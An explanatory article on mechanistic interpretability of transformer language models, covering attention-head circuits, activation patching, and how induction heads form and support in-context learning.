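# Circuits for induction, factual recall and relational reasoning in transformer language models

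## How a transformer computes and what a circuit is

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The people who train a model choose its architecture and training procedure, but they do not choose, and usually do not know, the steps by which the trained network gets from a prompt to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover those steps from the weights and the intermediate numbers that the network computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and is the source of much of the field's vocabulary.

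Much of this work studies three behaviours: continuing a sequence that already occurred in the prompt, recalling a fact stored in the weights, and answering based on how items relate to each other. Each can happen within one forward pass, the single run of computation from the prompt to the next-token prediction. Most of the evidence comes from small or openly published models. Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

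### From tokens to logits

A transformer processes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" as a sequence of tokens. For simplicity, we treat each of the eight words as one token, though real tokenisers often split rarer words into pieces. The model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix, $W_E$, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting eight vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

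Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Its MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at one position without looking at other positions. Writing $x$ for the residual stream as it enters the layer:

$$x' = x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

A vector added to the stream stays there unless a later component adds its negative. The equations omit layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each block, because most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

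A standard MLP layer computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ projects the vector $x$ into a larger space, where each coordinate is a neuron. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and $W_2$ projects the result back. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the layer as a kind of memory. Each neuron has an input vector that detects a pattern and an output vector that the layer adds to the stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern matched. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues built most of their theory on toy models without them because they had made much less progress on MLP neurons than on attention heads.

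After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, the one for "of", by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the model gets this prompt right, "Paris" has the highest logit.

Since every component writes by addition and the unembedding is linear, the logits split into a sum of separate contributions:

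$$\text{logits} = W_U x_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_U\,\text{head output} + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} W_U\,\text{MLP output}$$

All terms refer to the final position, and the final layer normalisation, which rescales the sum, is again left out. Because the terms are added together, a researcher can ask how much one head added to the score for "Paris". The first term goes directly from the embedding to the logits and depends only on the last token. It can therefore express little more than which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. It does not help with this prompt, because "of" alone does not indicate Paris. Information about the tower has to come from earlier positions, and only attention heads can move it to the final one.

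### Inside an attention head

A head first computes how much weight to give each position up to and including the current one. It then adds to the current position a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions. It has four weight matrices. Two of them produce a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the current position $i$ and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at each position $j$, and the match between query and key sets the attention pattern:

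$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad j \le i$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in which the head works, often 64 or 128. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. If three positions have scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The other two matrices produce the output:

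$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

When an attention head at "of" puts most of its weight on "Tower", it writes a transformed copy of the "Tower" vector into the residual stream at "of".

The four matrices act only in pairs. The score before scaling is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, so it depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. This product is called the QK circuit, and it determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$ is called the OV circuit, and it determines what the head writes once it attends to a position. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two circuits separately with a thought experiment. If one records every attention pattern from a run of an attention-only model, then runs the model again with those patterns held fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

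For a head in the first layer, whose input is the embeddings, both circuits expand into tables with one row and one column per vocabulary token. Each entry of $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$ gives the attention score between two tokens. Each entry of $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ gives the effect of attending to a particular token on the logit of a particular output token. A head is copying when attending to a token raises that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues counted 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, using a test based on the eigenvalues of the second table.

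The division between the QK and OV circuits also produces errors. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word attended to "keep", so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such mistakes often in one-layer models.

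Adhikari (2025) studied an even smaller case in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, training tiny models to read two names, one of which is then repeated, and output the other. A model with a single head failed. Its OV circuit copied names properly, but its QK circuit spread attention almost evenly, so each name got a probability of about one half. Two heads in the same layer were enough for perfect accuracy.

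Recent models keep this basic architecture but change some of its components. Llama 3 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of MLPs of which each token uses only a few (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

### How a later head uses an earlier one

From the second layer on, the vector that a head reads contains the output of earlier heads. That output can enter the later head through its key, its query or its value, and each route has a different effect.

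In K-composition, an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys, and therefore which positions match a given query. For instance, a previous-token head writes information about the preceding token into the current position. A later head can then find positions by the token just before them, and the induction circuit depends on this step.

In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes a later head's query, and so which tokens the later head attends to. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Mover heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Earlier inhibition heads write a signal that enters the movers' queries, so that the movers attend less to the repeated name.

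V-composition changes the content that the later head moves but not where it attends. In the same model, head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) attends from the second "John" to the first and writes a signal that the name has recurred. Head 7.9 reads this signal through its value matrix and passes it on. Two heads chained in this way act like a single head whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition cannot be reduced in this way because they change where the later head attends, which does not itself move information.

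Elhage and colleagues also proposed a way to measure composition from the weights alone. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 the score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the two products defined above and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means that head 2 computes its keys largely from the directions into which head 1 writes. The score shows that two heads could interact. Whether they do on a given prompt is a matter for experiment.

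### The three behaviours

Induction means continuing a repeated string. The cleanest test uses tokens drawn at random. After a sequence such as 71, 12, 905, 33, 71, 12, where each number stands for an arbitrary vocabulary item, the model should predict 905. The tokens have no usual order, so knowledge of language does not help and the model must rely on the prompt.

In factual recall, the model completes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The prompt names a subject and a relation but does not contain the answer, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights.

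Relational reasoning means working out an answer from how items are related. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents tasks such as completing "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". The model has to match the second "Mary" with the first, connect her to the dog, and connect the dog to its category.

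These steps use two kinds of relation. Some relations are stored in the weights and hold whatever the prompt contains, such as a dog being an animal or Paris being the capital of France. The prompt sets up others, such as Mary having the dog or two tokens in the prompt matching. Swapping the names in the first two sentences, so that Mary has the apple, changes the answer to "fruit" even though the stored relations stay the same. Experimenters often study the two kinds separately. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), for example, uses one family of tasks for stored relations, such as country and capital, and another for retrieval from the prompt, with sentences like the one about Mary and John in the store.

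The behaviours overlap. Ni and colleagues describe each of their tasks by two links, one used to find the right item in the prompt and one used to retrieve the answer from it. If both links are "same as", the task is to find an earlier key and repeat the value next to it, which is close to induction. The harder tasks replace one link, as in the Mary example, or both with a stored relation such as "kind of".

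### Circuits, and how to look for them

A forward pass can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are components, and an edge runs from one component to a later one if the first's output can enter the second's input. Because all components share the residual stream, edges also connect components many layers apart. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections proposed to carry out a given behaviour. (The word has a separate, narrower meaning in "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", which are parts of a single head.) *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small for choosing "Mary" in the sentence about the store.

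Researchers choose what counts as a node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) analyzes five models at two scales. The models have between 234 and 1,188 nodes when each node is an attention head or a whole MLP layer, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when each node is a single MLP neuron. Other researchers use features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to some concept. A circuit's size as a percentage of the model therefore means little unless the type of node is also given.

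To find out which components belong to a circuit, researchers need a measure of the behaviour. The usual one is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer. For the store sentence, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many other words could also follow.

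Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for preferring this measure. It cancels out whatever raises both names equally, such as a component that promotes names in general. It also reflects how the model computes logits, by adding up contributions from its components. Adding 2 to a logit has the same effect on the measure wherever the logit started, whereas it can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

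The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with an average, to see what the model loses. Wang and colleagues found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a typical value. They instead replaced each output with its mean over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. The mean keeps the information those sentences share, such as the fact that a head is writing a name, but removes information about which name it is. A proposed circuit can be tested by ablating everything outside it, and the circuit's faithfulness is how closely the ablated model reproduces the full model's behaviour. Ablating a single component can understate its importance because other components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair.

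Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal activation with the one recorded on another prompt and measures the change in the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits.
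3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the output saved in the first run.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" are 15 and 11 in the clean run, a difference of 4. In the corrupted run they are 10 and 12, a difference of −2. In the third run, with the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the landmark's name copied across, they are 13 and 12, a difference of 1. The patch has moved the logit difference by 3 out of a possible 6:

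$$\frac{1 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.5$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A value of 0.5 means that this one output carries enough information about the Eiffel Tower to close half the gap when it is placed in an otherwise unchanged run about the Colosseum.

The pair of prompts determines what such a number measures. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre identifies components that deal with the landmark. Pairing the English prompt with its Italian translation identifies components that represent the language. Changing "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" identifies components that select which attribute of the landmark to give. Components that behave identically on both prompts do not show up, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

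Repeating the third run for every head and MLP layer, one at a time, identifies candidate nodes. To find the edges, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. This method lets the replaced output of one head reach only a chosen target, such as the queries of a particular later head, while the heads in between keep their original outputs. If the logit difference falls, the first head affects the answer through that connection.

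## How induction heads copy a repeated sequence

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend from the current token to the token right after the earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In the sequence 71, 12, 905, 33, 71, 12, an induction head at the final 12 attends to 905 and raises its logit. Real heads have both properties to varying degrees, so researchers set a threshold for counting one as an induction head.

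### How induction differs from stored statistics

In ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model is copying from the prompt or recalling what it learned in training. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny". A model might continue with "Susie" because it learned in training that the two words go together, or because it found the earlier "Granny" in the prompt and copied the word after it.

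Repeated sequences of random tokens distinguish induction from the use of word-pair statistics. Knowing how often one token follows another in the training text does not help predict 905 after 12. An induction head predicts B after A B … A, whatever tokens A and B are. Olsson and colleagues allow that some heads may specialise in certain kinds of token, but the rule does not depend on a fixed list of pairs. The rule requires a match between tokens, whereas symbolic induction heads match the roles that tokens play in a pattern.

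One-layer models can also copy from the prompt, but they use skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of a source token earlier in the prompt, the current token, and a next token that the first two make more likely. Elhage and colleagues found one with "Israel" as the source, "K" as the current token and "nes" as the next, which helps spell "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. These patterns are fixed entries in the tables for each head's QK and OV circuits. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each OV table has about 2.5 billion entries.

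In many skip-trigrams, the predicted next token is a copy of the source token. The head attends to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training text, and raises their logits. One special case comes close to induction. Some tokenisers store " Ralph", with a leading space, as a single token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and then predict "alph". These heads work because their weights link those three tokens, and they would have no such link for 12 and 905.

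### The two-head circuit

The simplest induction circuit uses two heads in different layers. Take the sequence A B C A, where the right continuation is B.

In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends one step back at every position and adds information about the previous token to the residual stream. When B follows A, the residual stream at B therefore contains both the current token, B, and the previous token, A.

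The induction head, in a later layer, computes its query from the current token and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. At the final A, the query amounts to "preceded by A". The key at B matches it. Suppose that this match has a scaled score of 5 and that all other scores are 0:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Preceding token, as written by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C |
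| Score for the query at position 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from position 4 | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The softmax gives B a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3e^0} \approx \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

The induction head's OV circuit then reads the B stored at position 2 and writes a vector to position 4 that raises the logit of B. The QK circuit selected position 2 because of the A also stored there. If the model outputs B, the sequence becomes A B C A B. The query for B now matches the key at C, and the model continues with C. The circuit can repeat a passage of any length this way, one token at a time.

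If the current token has not occurred before, no key matches, but the head must still attend to some token because its softmax weights sum to one. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing to the residual stream.

A match on one token can also be ambiguous. In A B A C A, the keys at B and C both match the query for A, and with the same scores each gets a weight of about 0.49. Elhage and colleagues report that some two-layer models have an additional head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that induction heads can match on more than one token. They also note that models that add position vectors to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, can use a different algorithm. Such a model can look up the position of the earlier occurrence and attend to the position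 after it.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

In the first layer, a head's attention score depends only on the current token, the token it might attend to, and their positions. Induction also requires information about the token before the one it attends to. Compare these two sequences:

- A B D C A, which should continue with B
- D B A C A, which should continue with C

In both sequences, B is in the second position, C is in the fourth, and the final token is A. A first-layer head therefore computes the same scores for B and C in both sequences. The ratio between the attention on B and the attention on C is also the same, so a copying head that favours the right token in one sequence favours the wrong token in the other. Several heads in the same layer could handle particular cases, for example by having D at a certain position draw attention away from B, but none of them could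 make the key at B depend in general on what came before B.

An earlier layer solves the problem by moving that information into the key, which is an example of K-composition. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in ordinary one-layer models. But when they changed the architecture to blend each key with the previous token's key, one-layer models became much better at in-context learning.

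### Checking the mechanism in the weights

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer attention-only model. Using the composition score described in the previous section, they found strong K-composition between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. When they ran the model on a random sequence repeated three times, those second-layer heads attended to the tokens that induction would predict.

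K-composition shows that the induction heads' keys depend on what the previous-token head writes. It does not show that the heads match equal tokens or copy what they attend to. For these claims Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. They applied the test to two matrices, each with one row and one column per vocabulary token:

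$$M_{\text{copy}} = W_U W_{OV}^{\text{ind}} W_E, \qquad M_{\text{match}} = W_E^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$$

The labels "ind" and "prev" mark the weights of the induction head and the previous-token head. $M_{\text{copy}}$ is the OV table from the previous section, computed for the induction head. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. $M_{\text{match}}$ gives the attention score between the current token and the token before the attended position. Positive eigenvalues here mean that the score tends to be higher when the two tokens are the same. Dividing the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives a convenient summary, which is 1 if they are all positive and close to 0 for a typical random matrix. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices.

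Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by their high K-composition, but that did not make the test circular. The composition score measures only the size of the interaction, not its sign, so the selection did not guarantee that the matching matrix would favour equal tokens or that the OV circuits would copy.

Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but do not prove it for every token. For example, the matrix

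$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the entry in its top left corner means that the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues describe matrices with positive eigenvalues as copying on average.

They later corrected their figure of composition scores. Because of a bug, their software had computed a different quantity, which responded strongly to the link between previous-token and induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected figure shows more interaction between heads than they first reported. In particular, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. K-composition with the previous-token head, the circuit's main mechanism, remained as important as before.

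Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the attention patterns more directly in a replication that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He replaced each head's attention scores in a two-layer model with an idealised version and compared the increase in loss with the increase from ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to exact one-token matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore comes from attention that these rules do not capture.

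### Scoring heads in larger models

Weight analysis becomes much harder in models with many layers and MLPs, because the queries and keys then depend on many earlier components. Researchers therefore usually identify induction heads by their attention on random tokens. The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one. For a sequence of $L$ random tokens that repeats once, it is

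$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L} A_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

The token at position $i$ in the repeat first occurred at position $i-L$, so the head should attend to position $i-L+1$. A score of 1 means the head puts all its attention on that position.

*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) computed this score with 16 sequences of 128 tokens. Untrained models scored about 0.006, and heads that scored above 0.3 counted as induction heads. Heads whose average attention to the preceding position was above 0.5 counted as previous-token heads. These thresholds are conventions, so the number of induction heads found in a model depends partly on the threshold chosen.

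The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues measure copying, the other half of the definition, with a separate score. They pass the head's output on random tokens through the unembedding matrix, subtract the average logit and discard the negative values. They then calculate the share of the remaining increase that goes to the tokens the head attended to, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. In small attention-only models, both scores correlate well with the eigenvalue tests.

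A head can score high on prefix matching but low on copying. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found one head that scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helped with translation, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. It attended to the right places, but its output raised the logits of the exact tokens there much less than the first head's did.

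Induction heads tend to appear at different depths in different models. They formed in the last layer of small attention-only models, while in models with 24 and 40 layers, most formed in the first half of the layers. Using the behavioural definition, Tom Lieberum found candidate induction heads in several openly published models, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL.

### How the circuit forms in training

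Language models with at least two layers form induction heads within a short window early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. Training changes the weights gradually, but the heads form suddenly, partly because the parts of the circuit are of little use without each other. A previous-token head does not help with induction unless a later head reads its output, and the later head needs that output to find tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token.

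Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied these parts in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained small transformers on synthetic data while holding chosen activations at fixed values throughout training. This supplied one part of the computation, so they could observe how the other parts formed without waiting for it. They identified three subcircuits, which broadly correspond to attending to the previous token, matching and copying. The interaction between these subcircuits produces the sudden change. They also found that trained models can have several induction heads whose contributions add up.

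Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of a similar process. In their task, the model sees $N$ pairs, each made of an item (A) and its label (B), followed by one of the items again, and must produce that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. It keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates instead of adding the outputs together, which makes the information easier to follow.

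If each item and label has $D$ dimensions, this model has $28D^2$ parameters. Muşat and colleagues proved that training moves them within a 19-dimensional space, however large $D$ is. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the whole data distribution, and that the data have no preferred direction. The last assumption means, for example, that rotating all the items leaves the data distribution unchanged, so the average update has no preferred direction either. As a result, each block of the weight matrices has a simple form with one or two free numbers.

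In experiments, only 3 of the 19 numbers became large, and these implement an induction head:

- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item attend to the label whose preceding item matches it.
- $\gamma$ makes the model output the label that it retrieved.

When Muşat and colleagues trained these three numbers alone, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly faster.

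They also proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that the numbers grow in the reverse order of their use: $\gamma$ first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. At the start, attention is spread evenly, so the heads return an average of everything in the prompt. This average contains a trace of the right label, of size about $1/N$, so outputting it reduces the error a little and $\gamma$ grows. Even before $\alpha$ has grown, each label also retrieves a faint trace of its own item, which $\beta$ can use for matching. That signal passes through two averages and has a size of only about $1/N^2$, so $\beta$ grows after $\gamma$. Once both have grown, better attention to the previous item immediately reduces the error, and $\alpha$ grows quickly.

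The whole circuit therefore takes time proportional to $N^2$ to form for large $N$. If the number of pairs doubles, training takes about four times as long to produce an induction head. Experiments with the simplified model agreed with this. It is less clear whether the same law holds for language models, since they start from random weights, learn many other things at the same time, and read text in which repeated words often occur close together.

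Gonon and colleagues designed a benchmark that is closer to the standard architecture but still rules out memorisation. The prompt is a series of vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution, followed by a final vector that correlates with one of them, at a random position. The model must predict the vector that came after that position. Because every prompt contains new vectors, the model has no fixed associations to learn.

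A two-layer model with the architecture of Llama 3 made almost no progress at first, then improved suddenly. The scores for previous-token and induction heads stayed low during the plateau and rose to nearly 1 as the error fell. Previous-token heads always formed in an earlier layer than induction heads. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and tried the GPT-2 architecture, longer prompts and other training settings. Some settings delayed the improvement or prevented the model from solving the task, but every model that solved it had high scores for both kinds of head.

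The simultaneous rise is compatible with the fixed order that Muşat and colleagues proved. A prefix-matching score measures attention, not the matching weight itself, and the score cannot rise far until the previous-token head provides something to match. Muşat and colleagues also predict that the last step follows quickly. Both results are consistent with a long period of slow preparation, followed by a short period in which the complete circuit starts to work.

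Gonon and colleagues then tested whether the circuit was specific to Gaussian vectors. They froze the internal weights of a trained model and retrained only its input and output layers on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed by a model trained from scratch. On the original benchmark, models without attention, including recurrent networks and state-space models, had much larger errors than transformers of similar size, even after 30 times as many training steps.

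### Transplanting and rebuilding the circuit

Fittschen and colleagues asked how much a model benefits from starting its training with an induction circuit. They trained a 12-layer model with 127 million parameters on one set of texts, then reset its tokeniser, embeddings and output layer, which removed everything tied to particular tokens. They trained this model on new English text and compared it with a model that started from random weights.

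After 10 million words of the new text, earlier training on English had lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 45%. Earlier training on German lowered it by 35% and on Turkish by 37%, which suggests that most of the benefit did not come from knowledge of English. Training on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matching brackets, lowered it by only 11% and did not produce induction heads. The benefit from English began to shrink once the randomly initialised model formed its own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words.

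Fittschen and colleagues tested for a causal link by transplanting parts of the English-trained model into one with random weights. They also replaced the same parts of the trained model with random weights. The table gives the share of the full benefit that remained after 30 million words.

| Components | Transplanted into a random model | Randomised in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
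| First layer and 6 random heads | 37% | 28% |
| 2 previous-token heads and 4 induction heads | 15% | 59% |
| First layer, 2 previous-token heads and 4 induction heads | 79% | 6% |

The circuit accounts for most of the benefit, but the six heads do little without the first layer, which prepares the inputs they need. Three of the first layer's heads copy the current token into a form that later components can read. Its MLP writes nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads use this constant to attend by position alone. When Fittschen and colleagues set the MLP's output to zero, the score of one previous-token head fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but when they replaced the output with its average, the score was 1.00.

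A constant can help because this model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, by an angle that grows with the position in the text. If the query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, the attention score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between them:

$$\text{score}(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

Each $p$ is a pair of coordinates that rotates at its own speed $\theta_p$, with strength $A_p$ and an offset $\varphi_p$ that the weights determine. If $\varphi_p = \theta_p$, the cosine is largest at $\Delta = 1$, the previous token. The trained heads use quickly rotating pairs to favor the previous token. Slowly rotating pairs subtract a roughly constant amount over short distances, which pushes the scores of more distant tokens below zero.

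Fittschen and colleagues used these measurements to write the whole circuit by hand into a model with random weights, without copying any trained weights. Its induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training. After training on 30 million words, the model had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the model trained on English first and 88.4 for the one that started from random weights alone. This is unusually strong evidence that the description of the circuit is right, because a mistake in an essential step would probably have stopped the handwritten circuit from working.

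The benefit did not last. After 300 million words, the English-trained model was less than 1% ahead of the baseline, within the variation between runs, while a model trained on Shuffle-Dyck was 3% ahead. An induction circuit helps a model early in training, but ordinary training soon produces one anyway. The detailed analysis covers only one small architecture, and models that encode position differently may use another mechanism to find the previous token.

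### Models with a built-in copying head

If training produces induction heads because copying is useful, a model with another way to copy should need fewer of them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, built such models. They added a component that points to earlier positions in the prompt and predicts the tokens found there. The final prediction combines this with the usual one:

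$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

$p_{\text{LM}}(v)$ is the ordinary probability of token $v$, and $p_{\text{copy}}(v)$ is the total weight that the copying component gives to positions containing $v$. The model computes a new $\lambda$ for each prediction. If the copying component gives "Susie" a probability of 0.9, the ordinary output gives it 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5. Training uses only the usual next-token objective, so the model has to learn when to copy without explicit labels.

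Godey and Artzi compared models with 1.7 billion parameters on repeated random sequences. On sequences with a total length of 128 tokens, the models with a copying component had 4 induction heads, against 13 to 15 in ordinary models, counted with the same threshold of 0.3. The models with a copying component still copied better. Those with at least some layers that could attend to the whole prompt predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. The ordinary model with full attention got worse as sequences grew longer, and at 2,048 tokens its predictions were worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how well a model copies.

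The output layer seems to cause part of the difficulty for ordinary models. During training, the error signal for a whole vocabulary passes back through a vector with far fewer dimensions, and most of it is lost. The copying component provides another route for that signal. When Godey and Artzi blocked the signal from reaching the rest of the model through this route, most of the improvement in language modelling disappeared. The component also did not improve models that predict single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 symbols is small enough to avoid the bottleneck.

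## Do induction heads account for in-context learning?

Language models usually predict a text better the more of it they have read, and they can often do a new task after seeing a few examples. Researchers call both abilities in-context learning, meaning that the prompt improves the model's predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including those that match text loosely as well as exactly, might account for most in-context learning in large models, but they described their evidence as preliminary and indirect. Later experiments support the narrower claim that induction heads explain much of the improvement on text that repeats, and that other heads matter more when a model learns a task from examples.

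### Two measures of in-context learning

One measure is how much the loss falls along a text. The loss at a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Olsson and colleagues compared the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens:

$$\text{gain} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

If a model's loss is 0.4 nats lower at the 500th position than at the 50th, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, call this drop in loss the token-loss difference.

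The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model completes a task correctly after a few examples. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", which should continue with "Cairo". They call such tasks abstractive because the answer is not in the prompt. In an extractive task, such as picking the first word of a list, the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

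Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure because it does not depend on a particular set of tasks. They acknowledged that it also fails to isolate specific behaviours, and most of the later disagreement comes from their choice of this measure.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models throughout training, including small models with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and a series of larger models with up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the gain rose abruptly, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change. It appears as a bump in the training loss. In the largest models, it happens only 1–2% of the way through training. The standard one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, never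 gained much from context.

Predictions of individual tokens also changed in ways consistent with copying. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

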